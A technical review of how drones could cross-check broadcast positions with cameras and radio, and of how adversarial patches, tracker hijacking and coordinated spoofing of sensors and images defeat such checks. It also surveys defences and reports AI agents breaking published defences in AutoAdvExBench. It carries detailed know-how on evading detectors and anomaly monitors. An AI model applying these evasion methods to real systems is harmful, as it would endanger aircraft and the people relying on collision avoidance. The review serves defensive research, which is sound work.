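A report that places a ghost in clear view passes only if the detector keeps drawing a box inside the gate as the gate moves along the reported path. Attacks on the image data can create false boxes. One from *TOG* (2020) made the detector return many high-confidence boxes with no object inside. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) describes another that adds false detections of a class the attacker chooses. There is less evidence that physical patterns can do this. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used stickers to make a detector find stop signs that didn't exist, but they call these results preliminary.

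The attacker also can't put a sticker on empty sky. They would have to fly something to the ghost's position, and a cheap drone with no pattern on it would be enough to make the false report appear correct.

The false boxes in *TOG* were imprecise, but precision matters less when the gate is wide. The gate in the earlier example covers 11 per cent of the picture. If an attack scatters ten boxes at random, the chance that at least one falls inside is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69 per cent. With centimetre-accurate positions, the gate shrinks to about 1 per cent of the picture, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. However, ten drones appearing at once in an empty sky would be suspicious. The receiver could respond by raising P_F, its estimate of how often a box lands in the gate by accident, which would make each hit weak evidence for the reported position.

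Suppose a real drone is in view but reports a position far outside normal error. Hiding the drone from the image model removes the unexplained detection at its true position, but the gate at the reported position is still empty, so belief in the report falls with every frame. To pass a check with a high detection probability, the attacker also has to make a box appear at the reported position.

Raven's attacks mostly don't require fooling the image model. In one deadlock attack, a single message moved the reported position by 2.2 metres. At a distance of 50 metres, a shift of that size directly across the line of sight would put the drone 44 pixels from the predicted point. The ordinary GNSS and heading errors in the earlier example come to 59 pixels, so d² is about 0.6, far below the limit of 9.21. Even if GNSS corrections removed nearly all the position error, the 1-degree heading error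 would keep d² at about 6, and the report would still pass. At 20 metres with those corrections, d² would be nearly 40, and the check would reject the report. The attacker therefore has to fool the image model only if the receiver has very accurate positions and a close view.

A camera provides no evidence about a reported position outside its field of view. ViSafe's cameras don't cover about three-quarters of all directions, and an attacker could place a ghost in any of them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still recommends optical sensing and LiDAR among the ways to cross-check ADS-B, but it warns that such checks depend heavily on which sensors are available.

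| False report | What the camera must record for it to pass | Could a pattern achieve this? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost in clear view | A drone in empty sky, moving along the reported path | Only with an object there to carry it |
| Real drone, reported far from its true position | A drone at the reported position and none at the true one | It might hide the drone, but is unlikely to make it appear elsewhere |
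| Real drone, reported within normal GNSS error | The drone where it really is | No pattern needed |
| Any position outside the field of view | Nothing | No pattern needed |

These entries follow from the geometry and from separate experiments. They are not results from tests of a complete check.

### Who can put a pattern in view?

An attacker who forges a broadcast from far away controls only the message and can't put a pattern on the drone whose position is false or reach the receiver's camera. Neither can an attacker who spoofs a neighbour's GNSS receiver, because the neighbour is an honest drone with its ordinary paint. Either attacker could fly a second drone with a pattern on it, but that means bringing equipment close to the victim, and a pattern on one drone does not ordinarily hide another.

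The combination that Yeke and colleagues propose is most realistic for only one of their three kinds of attacker, the insider, because an insider can paint the drone it controls.

Even then, the pattern moves with the drone. It might make the detector miss the drone or draw the box too small. But to support a report that is wrong by 5 metres to the side when the drone is 50 metres away, it would have to make the detector draw a box fourteen drone widths from the drone. The pattern could more easily support an error in distance by shrinking the box, as in the FlyTrap experiments. This is probably the most useful thing an insider's pattern could do at close range, where a camera might otherwise notice the error.

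### A wrong label is not a wrong place

An obvious objection to the stop-sign evidence that Yeke and colleagues cite is that a position check depends on where an object is, not what it is. A stop sign that a classifier reads as a speed limit is still an object at the side of the road. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that two ordinary detectors still found the altered signs. The original study had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which probably removed much of the effect of distance and viewing angle that a detector has to handle.

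The objection holds against attacks that change only the label. One attack in *TOG* left the boxes in place but made the detector label a person on a bicycle as a dog on a horse. A check that accepted any object inside the gate would be unaffected, but it would also accept birds. If this raised P_F from 0.01 to 0.1 and the detection probability were 0.8, a hit would multiply the odds that a report is true by 8 instead of 80. A miss would change the odds about as much as before.

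Attacks that remove the box are harder to counter. Eykholt and colleagues redesigned their patterns to fool a detector, YOLO v2, which then failed to recognise the stop sign in about 85 per cent of laboratory frames. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5 per cent of frames with a full-size poster over the sign and 63.5 per cent with stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, in 85.9 per cent of laboratory frames and 40.2 per cent of outdoor ones. These attacks worked from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away.

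The researchers searched for patterns that lowered the detector's score for "stop sign", so in some of the failed frames the detector may have drawn a box around the sign but given it another label. A position check that ignored labels would still have passed in those frames.

### Removing a box or moving it

A tracker makes it harder to hide a drone that the camera has already found. It typically starts a track only after several consecutive frames with a detection, and drops it only after a longer run without one. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang et al., 2024) reports that an attack that only removes bounding boxes must succeed in at least 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect on a self-driving car's perception. An attack with an independent 90 per cent chance of working in each frame would meet that threshold in only about 1.4 per cent of attempts.

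An insider who hides from the beginning has an easier task. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to start a track, a pattern that lowers the per-frame detection probability from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the chance of starting one in the first three frames from 51 to 12.5 per cent. The pattern only has to delay the track until the receiver has too little time to turn.

An attacker has to fool the detector for far fewer frames to move a box than to remove it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that, in digital tests, an attack could take over a track after fooling the detector for two or three frames on average. The attack erases the true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker treats the new box as the same object, calculates a false sideways speed, and continues the track in that direction.

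Ma and colleagues did this with a printed patch on the back of a real car. The attack succeeded in an average of 77.5 per cent of outdoor tests, and perception was normal without the patch. They knew everything about the detector but not the details of the tracker. In simulations with complete driving software, the attack caused collisions or unnecessary emergency stops in an average of 81.3 per cent of runs.

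These results are strong evidence that an attacker can change where a vision system places an object. But the tracker will only link the false box to the same object if the box is close to the expected position, so most of the movement has to come from the tracker's own prediction. If the attack gives the track a false speed of 4 pixels per frame, the track would need 25 frames without a correction to drift 100 pixels, which is equivalent to 5 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A visual check can prevent this by comparing reports only with new detections, not with a predicted track. Whenever the patch failed, detecting the drone at its true position would then contradict the false report.

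A tracker can also confuse two objects even when every box is correct. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that causes this with movement alone. The attacker approaches another person or vehicle, then speeds up or slows down so that the tracker's prediction for the attacker fits the other object better. The tracker then gives the attacker's identity number to that object. In simulation, the attack always worked against SORT, whose algorithm the researchers knew, and up to 93 per cent of the time against five other trackers. Simpler movements that a person could perform worked in up to 45 per cent of real-world tests.

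A track swap matters if a receiver links each sender to a track once and then relies on that link. After a swap, the receiver would compare an insider's reports with an honest drone's movements, and might reject the honest drone's reports. It could instead match each report separately, but then any drone inside the gate could confirm any other drone's report. The problem is likely to be worse in a dense swarm. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) found that simulated blur and noise lowered newer trackers' scores for linking objects between frames by 8 to 9 points, and that such attacks worked better in crowded scenes.

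### One message against several frames

A false message can affect a robot as soon as its avoidance software reads it, but a visual check needs several frames. The robots in Raven's tests chose a new velocity every half second, enough time for a camera taking ten pictures a second to provide five frames. If the detection probability is 0.8, three misses are enough to cast serious doubt on a ghost, so the check could expose it before the next decision. At a detection probability of 0.2, the belief that the ghost is a real robot is still 0.87 after five misses.

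The check helps only if the avoidance software waits for it, and waiting is risky when the report is true. Three frames take 0.3 seconds, and two drones closing at 30 metres per second cover 9 metres of the gap between them in that time. Yeke and colleagues suggest smoothing out sudden changes in incoming data so that one false message has less effect. This would also give the camera more time to check the message, but it would slow the robot's response to a neighbour that had really turned.

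### When the attacker controls both channels

The argument that fooling the image model defeats the check is strongest if the attacker can falsify both the report and the image so that they agree. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) tested a similar idea on a single simulated drone, which used a downward-facing camera to find a square marker on a moving ground vehicle and then followed the vehicle or landed on it.

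The researchers gave the attacker a great deal of access. The attacker could read and replace the drone's camera images, GPS data and motion-sensor data during the flight, and had a mathematical model of how the drone flies. The attack has three parts, which it repeats at every time step:

1. It calculates a false deviation, s, that grows as a real movement would. If x̂ is the attacker's estimate of the drone's state, u the motor commands and f the flight model, the next deviation is f(x̂, u) − f(x̂ − s, u).
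2. It changes the sensor readings to match a drone in state x̂ − s. If h is the function that converts a state into sensor readings, the attacker adds h(x̂ − s) − h(x̂) to the real readings, which keeps their natural noise.
3. It redraws the marker in the image at the position and size it would have from that false state.

The drone's sensors and camera then agree while the drone moves away from where it should be. When following a vehicle, the drone strayed by up to 3 metres before the vehicle left the camera's view. When landing, it strayed by 1 metre. Two anomaly detectors, a chi-squared test and a neural network, raised alarms about 1 per cent of the time during the attacks, the same as their false-alarm rate. Making the initial deviation ten times larger raised the alarm rate to between 26 and 79 per cent, depending on the task and detector. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore has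 to start with a small deviation and wait longer for the drone to stray.

Altering only the images was much less successful. In one task, the chi-squared detector caught 79 per cent of attacks at a deviation of 0.4 metres and all of them at 0.6 metres or more. In the other, it caught 65 per cent at 0.4 metres and 81 per cent at 0.5. The drone moved in response to the false images, but its other sensors still recorded its true movement.

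Likewise, a position check that compares two channels can expose an attacker who controls only the message, if the error is large enough, but not one who controls both channels and keeps them consistent. The experiment does not show that small noise would be enough to control the second channel, because Khazraei and colleagues redrew part of the scene and the program that found the marker used a conventional image filter.

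An attacker who can rewrite a drone's own GPS data and images can steer it directly, and so would also have little need for a neighbour's false report. Yeke and colleagues excluded direct attacks on the victim because earlier studies had covered them.

An insider with two similar drones might more easily make false reports agree with the camera by having each drone report the other's position. The camera would find a drone in both places, and the check would accept both reports. The receiver could still avoid the drones' current positions, but if the messages also included intended paths, it would predict that each drone would go where the other was going.

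### What should the robot do after a mismatch?

If the robot ignores the report, it is relying on vision again. That is right if the camera is correct. But if the camera has missed a real drone, perhaps because an attacker has hidden it, the robot has discarded a correct report and may fly into the drone.

The robot could instead keep clear of both the reported position and any drone it observes. In the earlier example, a false report made drone V turn towards the real drone T instead of flying straight between T and a mast. If V's camera detects T and V avoids both T's true position and its reported one, no gap is wide enough to fly through. V has to turn about 25 degrees right to go around the mast, or about 28 degrees left to go around T. It turns right and avoids a collision, but the attacker has still determined its route, which takes it more than 9 metres off its line.

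Ghosts could close a passage. V needs 8 metres between obstacles, so five ghosts spaced evenly across a 40-metre-wide street would leave no usable gap. V would have to turn back or wait unless it could climb over them. An attacker could do this remotely with forged messages, without hiding anything from V's camera.

A better rule would weigh the two risks. Let b be the belief that the report is true, C the cost of a collision and D the cost of a detour. If ignoring a true report would lead to a collision, the robot should ignore it only when

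b · C < D.

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a detour, b has to fall below 0.001 before the robot stops avoiding the reported position. With the starting belief of 0.95 and P_F of 0.01 used earlier, this takes 7 consecutive misses at a detection probability of 0.8, 15 at 0.5 and 47 at 0.2. At ten pictures a second, the robot would avoid a ghost for 0.7 to 4.7 seconds, or longer if successive pictures are not independent. An attacker can therefore herd a cautious robot to some extent even when its camera works properly, and can send a new ghost when the robot rejects the old one.

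The robot could react faster by ignoring every later message from a sender whose report failed the check. But if messages aren't authenticated, an attacker could send false reports in an honest drone's name until its neighbours ignored that drone.

Repeated false alarms can also lead people to stop using a safety system. *A View from the Cockpit* describes simulator tests in which 30 Airbus A320 pilots faced wireless attacks on three safety systems, including collision avoidance. In 38 per cent of cases, the pilots switched the affected system off entirely. Drone operators might also switch off a visual check that kept diverting their aircraft.

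Crewed aircraft have a better alternative because they can measure a neighbour's range by radio. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* explains that the collision-avoidance system checks a reported position when it first acquires an aircraft, then switches to regular measurements of its own if that aircraft becomes a near threat. Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance*, a report on flight tests in 2025, describes a system for drones and other aircraft that also uses its own measurements when a reported position fails the check. A single camera is a poorer substitute because its distance errors can be larger than the false shifts that Raven typically needs.

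## How well do defences of the vision system hold up?

Defences can make an object detector much harder to fool, but none stops every attack. In one of the best recent results, a specially trained detector scored 60 per cent against patterned clothing that reduced an ordinary detector's score to almost zero. Many other defences failed once an attacker took them into account. The main experiments protected detectors of people and cars, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the defences would work on a drone looking for other drones.

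### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked pictures. In the notation used earlier for attacks, the objective is to

minimise, over θ, the average over training pictures (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ].

The part in brackets is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. Attacking each picture with ten PGD steps makes training take about eleven times as much computing as usual, but the finished model runs at normal speed.

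Image classifiers have the longest record of results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of the four tests, which use the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

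| Test and limit on noise | Robust models: no attack | Robust models: attacked | Best ordinary model: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap in the last column comes from comparing older designs with the best available. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust ones scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures, but only 75.3 per cent of pictures altered with noise that a person would hardly notice. The newest CIFAR-10 model in the comparison dates from 2024.

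### Robust detectors

A visual check needs a detector, and an attacker is more likely to use a printed pattern against it than faint noise. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors against both. Their program puts a patch at a random place on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affect the loss most. It also adds noise of up to 4/255 to the whole picture. Each gradient calculation updates both the attack and the model, so training takes about as long as usual.

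They tested the result on people, giving the attacker full knowledge of each detector and its defence. The scores are average precision, where a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

| Defence | Photographs: no attack | Printed patch | Simulated people: no attack | Repeating pattern on clothes | Camouflage on clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
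| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi, which masks suspicious areas | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| AdvOD, trained on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than a point. A separate comparison gives some idea of why it works. When trained on patches alone, the detector scored 35 per cent against the printed patch, no better than an undefended detector. Adding the faint noise to the training raised that to 73 per cent, even though the noise looks nothing like a patch.

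These results came from the Faster R-CNN detector. On DN-DETR, a detection transformer, PBCAT scored only 16.8 per cent against the repeating pattern. The attacks in the table were digital, a choice the researchers defend by arguing that printed versions usually work less well. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing, and it found the wearers in most frames.

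Adversarial training is weaker against attacks unlike those used in training. *AdROD* (2026), which presents another robust detector for driving, reports that a detector trained against patches on people was noticeably worse at finding attacked stop signs than one trained against patches on stop signs. RobustDet adjusts its own filters when a picture appears to contain an attack, but according to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), its mean average precision is still at least 20 points lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

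A box can also score well but be too inaccurate for a position check. In the table above, a box that lies inside the true box counts as correct even if it has only 71 per cent of the true width and height. Software that used the width of such a box to estimate distance would put a drone 50 metres away at 70 metres. Tests of a defence for visual checks would therefore have to report errors in the box's width and position as well as average precision.

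### ARMOR and the view from above

Detectors for aerial pictures have an extra problem, because there are often only a few hundred labelled examples from the place where they will work. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, designed a defence for this situation. ARMOR adds no adversarial patterns during training. It trains a detector in three stages:

1. It trains normally on the available pictures.
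2. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels on each object. This teaches the detector to rely on the object and to tolerate a patch.
3. It mixes the original pictures back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out ones starts to mark objects all over a normal background.

The researchers used the street and car-park pictures that Du and colleagues collected for their attack on aerial detectors. A transferred patch is calculated on the undefended model by an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An adaptive patch is calculated with full knowledge of the trained detector. The table gives the detector's average confidence that each car is there. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.5.

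| Test | Undefended | Ordinary further training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transferred patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, adaptive patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed transferred patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone, transferred patch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park from a drone, adaptive patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
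| Toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This is a large improvement, and it remains after printing. But the average confidence of 0.62 is not the probability of detection. Confidence varied between cars with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the values were normally distributed, about 73 per cent of cars would be above the threshold. A tracker that needs three detections in a row would then start a track in the first three frames only 39 per cent of the time, assuming the frames are independent.

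The most effective variant of the adaptive attack started from a random pattern instead of the transferred patch and lowered ARMOR's average to 0.48. That is just below the threshold, so the detector would probably miss around half the cars.

For detect-and-avoid, the motion-blur result is the most worrying. Motion blur alone, without any attack, reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, while the other two models stayed above 0.9. The researchers suspect that ARMOR had learned to rely on details of the cars that look different when blurred. A drone crossing the camera's view at speed would also be blurred, so ARMOR might lower the detection probability for honest neighbours. Blacking out the background may also help less when the background is plain sky.

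### Filters that look for tampering

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes robust training from robust inference, which leaves the model unchanged and cleans its input or checks its output. Robust inference is attractive because it can protect a detector that somebody else has trained. SAC, for example, uses a second network to find and cover adversarial patches. Jedi finds patches by looking for areas with unusually dense detail, and PAD by looking for areas that differ from their surroundings or compress differently.

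In the PBCAT tests, ten defences that did not use adversarial training scored between 19 and 64 per cent against an adaptive printed patch. The undefended detector scored 37 per cent, so some of the defences lowered its score. Against the patterned clothing, none of the ten scored above 6 per cent.

The filters did poorly on aerial pictures too. SHIELD compresses each picture as a JPEG to remove fine adversarial detail. It worked well against patches of random pixels, but patches meant for printing are smooth enough to survive compression. In one example, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested SHIELD, PAD and a third defence, randomised smoothing, using patches calculated against the detector alone. An attacker who also allowed for the filter might have done better.

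### Why so many published defences failed

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples don't work. Most had passed their developers' own tests, but those tests often used a standard attack that the defence happened to disrupt, and a small change to the attack made it work again.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the model receives the picture. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails, which makes the model look robust. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when running the model but leaves it out when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but often good enough for the attack to succeed.

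A separate alarm doesn't solve the problem if it is also a learned model. Let D(x) be the alarm's score for a picture x. The attacker can search for the change δ that makes

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

as large as possible, where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding the alarm. Random changes to the picture, such as resizing it by a different amount each time, are no better. The attacker averages over many of them, just as when designing a printed pattern to work from many viewpoints.

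For this reason, a fixed set of attacks can give only an upper limit on a model's robustness. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and aims to give the best known estimate of each model's robustness. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences because it doesn't rely on hiding the gradient, although it does depend on the attacks chosen for training.

### AI systems that break defences

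Designing an adaptive attack used to need a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can do it. The agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to produce images that fool the defended classifier. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those 46 papers and 24 simplified defences from a teaching course.

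In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21 per cent of the real defences. In the later conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of them, and the agents together broke 37 per cent. Opus 4 also broke 79 per cent of the teaching examples, which suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one of these implementations doesn't prove the defence can never work, since it may not have been run with its best settings. Agents have become much better at programming since these 2025 models, so the share of defences they can break is probably higher now.

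In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents take turns writing attacks and defences for robots over eight rounds. The defending agent for a simulated car added a way to recover by controlling the car directly. The one for a walking robot changed how the software checked incoming data about the robot's state. Each change helped with its task, but neither was shown to give lasting robustness.

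A published defence may therefore protect a drone operator only briefly. An attacker who has the paper and the code can test a pattern against the defence before the flight, while the operator may be unable to change the detector until the flight is over.

### What a certificate covers

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability p, which must be above one half, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then no change smaller than

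R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture. Because the program has to estimate p from a sample, the guarantee also has a small stated chance of being wrong.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58. That covers a change of about 0.01 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture. But turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.7. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even one completely altered pixel, and a printed patch alters many.

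A related method, median smoothing, is closer to what a position check needs because its guarantee covers where the object is, not just its label. It runs a detector on the noisy copies and takes the median position of each edge of the box. For any change to the picture smaller than σ, each median edge is guaranteed to stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the positions found in the noisy copies. However, Wang, Lau and colleagues call smoothing impractical because it takes thousands of detector runs per picture. With 2,000 copies and ten pictures a second, a drone would have to run its detector 20,000 times a second.

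ObjectSeeker is a certified defence against patches that hide objects. It covers different parts of the picture in turn and runs the detector on what remains. If it covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object. For patches up to a stated size, the certificate guarantees that a box will remain on the object, but not that the box will have the right width. *AdROD* found ObjectSeeker less effective when the patch overlaps the object, and Wang, Lau and colleagues add that several patches or a large one can defeat it. On a small drone, the patch would be on the drone itself, so covering the patch would leave very little to detect.

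*LipSSD* (July 2026) still described certified defences for object detection as at an early stage. None of them certifies the final decision about a reported position, because that decision also depends on the tracker, the gate and GNSS accuracy.

### Checks for consistency

A pattern may fool a detector but produce detections that are implausible over time. A bounding box might suddenly jump, or a person might appear to move like a car. Several defences check for such inconsistencies. Xie and colleagues, who built the FlyTrap umbrella to pull person-following drones closer, designed some patterns specifically to pass these checks.

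Their method adds the check's requirements to the search for a pattern. The original search looks for colours that make the tracker draw a small box with high confidence. The extended search also requires the box to have the proportions of a standing person, or a second model to detect a person in a natural pose in the same place. It can also make the box shrink gradually over a series of simulated distances, so that the drone's approach looks like a response to somebody walking away.

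Xie and colleagues tested three checks. PercepGuard classifies a moving object from its last ten boxes, and their version raised an alarm if the object wasn't classified as a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. VisionGuard checks for unexpected changes in the drone's own movement. The table gives the average alarm rates for PercepGuard and VOGUES on recorded video.

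| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Original pattern | Pattern designed for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The redesigned pattern almost completely evaded PercepGuard. The result for VOGUES is less clear, because it still raised an alarm about half the time, far more often than in normal tracking. The researchers count this as a success for the attack because an ordinary umbrella caused even more alarms, so a drone that has to tolerate umbrellas would also have to tolerate their pattern. That argument would not apply to detect-and-avoid, where a neighbouring drone has no legitimate reason to carry an umbrella.

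VisionGuard missed the attack at every threshold the researchers tried, even those low enough to raise false alarms during normal tracking. But this was a simulation with one attacked sequence and one normal one, each about 13 seconds long, and they didn't fly any of these redesigned patterns against the commercial drones.

Evading the checks weakened the attack only slightly. The patterns' scores in digital tests fell by less than 10 percentage points for most trackers and rose for one. Xie and colleagues also explain how the same method might get around two other checks, PhyScout and PhySense, but they didn't test it against either.

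A defence must run quickly to be usable on a drone. One published defence for trackers removes adversarial noise by repeatedly calculating gradients for every picture, and Xie and colleagues consider this too slow for a drone in flight. A tracker that processes fewer pictures per second is also more likely to lose its target between pictures.

### Training against the errors that cause collisions

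Another approach accepts that the detector will make mistakes and tries to make the dangerous ones less common. In the risk-driven design described earlier, Corso and colleagues reduced near mid-air collisions by 37 per cent without changing the avoidance logic. They first calculated the expected future cost of detecting or missing an intruder in each situation. They then trained the detector on the loss

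L + λ · [ p · Q(detected) + (1 − p) · Q(missed) ],

where L is the usual loss, p the detector's confidence, Q the expected cost, and λ the weight given to risk.

Suppose the cost is 0.1 if the detector finds an intruder and 0.4 if it misses it. Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the part in brackets from 0.25 to 0.13, so the detector learns to be more confident in such situations. If a collision is inevitable, the two costs are equal and the term has no effect. The costs differ most when the aircraft has just enough time left to avoid the intruder.

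The same calculation can also guide the choice of training pictures. Generating extra pictures of the riskiest situations reduced near-collisions by 33 per cent on its own, whereas the new loss alone gave only a slight improvement. Corso and colleagues trained three detectors with each method and tested them on 1,000 simulated encounters.

They counted only missed aircraft as dangerous, reasoning that a false detection makes a flight less efficient but doesn't raise the risk of collision. That is reasonable for a system that avoids whatever it detects. In a position check, a false detection can confirm a ghost, so the training would need to penalise false detections too.

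These simulations included no attacker, so the 37 per cent is an average over ordinary errors. An attacker would try to cause a miss when it matters most. The risk ratio, the usual measure of a detect-and-avoid system, has the same limitation if the test encounters contain no attacks. A natural next experiment would combine the two methods by running adversarial training mainly on the situations where a miss is most likely to end in a collision. Corso and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety and that a system trained this way still needs separate validation.

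### When the detector is in doubt

A runtime monitor is software that checks the detector's output during flight and alerts the avoidance logic when that output looks unreliable. Consistency checks can do this, but even a low false-alarm rate per picture can produce frequent alarms. If a monitor flags 3.7 per cent of normal pictures, as VOGUES did, a camera taking ten pictures a second will trigger a false alarm about every 2.7 seconds.

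If alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce false warnings to about one every 33 minutes. Under the same assumption, and given the 52.4 per cent alarm rate for VOGUES, this rule would catch the redesigned FlyTrap pattern within a second about 56 per cent of the time. Real alarms tend to come in runs, so false warnings would be more frequent than one every 33 minutes.

After a warning, the safest response is usually to gain time. In the earlier example, two small drones approached each other at a combined 30 metres per second and could detect each other at 57 metres, which left 1.9 seconds. If drone A is already hovering when it detects B, the closing speed is 15 metres per second and A has 3.8 seconds, so it can collect twice as many pictures before it has to choose a direction.

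But an attacker may want the drone to stop. Yeke and colleagues used false reports to cause deadlock and delay, among other outcomes. If a monitor makes the drone hover whenever the picture looks suspicious, an attacker can stop the drone by setting off the monitor, without having to fool the detector. An ordinary umbrella set off VOGUES in two-thirds of cases.

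## What can check a reported position without vision?

Radio can provide much of the evidence that a camera can't. Cryptography can stop an outsider from sending messages in another drone's name, and measurements of a radio signal can show roughly where it came from. A timed radio exchange gives a neighbour's distance, which a single camera estimates badly. Adversarial patterns don't affect these checks. But most radio checks still compare their result with GNSS positions that may be several metres off, so they miss many of the small false reports that a visual check also misses.

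### Proving who sent a message

*TBRD* adds authentication to Remote ID with an existing protocol called TESLA. The drone protects each message with a secret key and publishes the key a second later:

1. Before the flight, the operator's phone picks a random key and applies a hash to it again and again. A hash is a calculation that is easy to do forwards but not backwards. The result is a chain of keys, one for each second of the flight. The drone uses them in reverse order, so a published key doesn't reveal the next one.
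2. The phone loads the keys onto the drone and registers the end of the chain, K₀, with a trusted server.
3. In second i, the drone broadcasts its position, a code calculated from the message and the key Kᵢ, and the previous key, Kᵢ₋₁.
4. A receiver stores the message until Kᵢ arrives in the next one. It then recalculates the code and hashes Kᵢ back to K₀ to confirm that the key belongs to a registered flight.

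Once a drone has published a key, anyone can use it to forge a message, so receivers must reject messages that arrive late. This works only if all the clocks, which get their time from GNSS, agree closely.

The developers compared the code with a digital signature on an ESP32-S3, a small processor common in Remote ID transmitters. Calculating the code took 10 milliseconds. Signing took 1.2 seconds, too long for a drone that must send a message every second. The processor also drew more power while signing (216 milliwatts against 129), so each signature used about 200 times as much energy as the code. The authentication data took up 68 bytes, compared with 139 for the signature alone. However, the signature used an unusually large 512-bit key to match the strength of the code. Signatures made with Ed25519, a widely used scheme with a 256-bit key, take up only 64 bytes, so the saving in message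 size may disappear in practice.

The main drawback for collision avoidance is the delay. A receiver can't reject a forged message until the next key arrives a second later, and by then two drones closing at 30 metres per second are 30 metres closer. The receiver also needs K₀ from the server. A police officer can look it up after the flight, but a drone would need a data link or a list downloaded before take-off.

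In a simulation, four drones crossed a 40-metre square and used ORCA to avoid each other. Five ghosts made all four change their paths, though none collided. With authentication, the drones ignored ten ghosts because the attacker couldn't register the ghosts' key chains with the server, even though the chains were valid.

A registered operator who lies would still pass this check, and so would an honest drone with a spoofed GNSS receiver.

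### What the signal reveals about its source

To check the position itself, a receiver has to measure something that depends on where the transmitter is. Signal strength falls with distance. Arrival times at several receivers give differences in distance, but an error of 10 nanoseconds between two receivers' clocks changes the calculated difference by 3 metres. An antenna array can measure the direction of the signal, which is the same information a camera gives.

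Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, is a less direct check because it mainly tests the reported velocity. At Remote ID's usual frequency of 2.4 gigahertz, an approach speed of 30 metres per second raises the received frequency by about 240 hertz. If a drone reports its position with a constant 5-metre error, its reported velocity is still correct, so the Doppler shift will hardly reveal the error.

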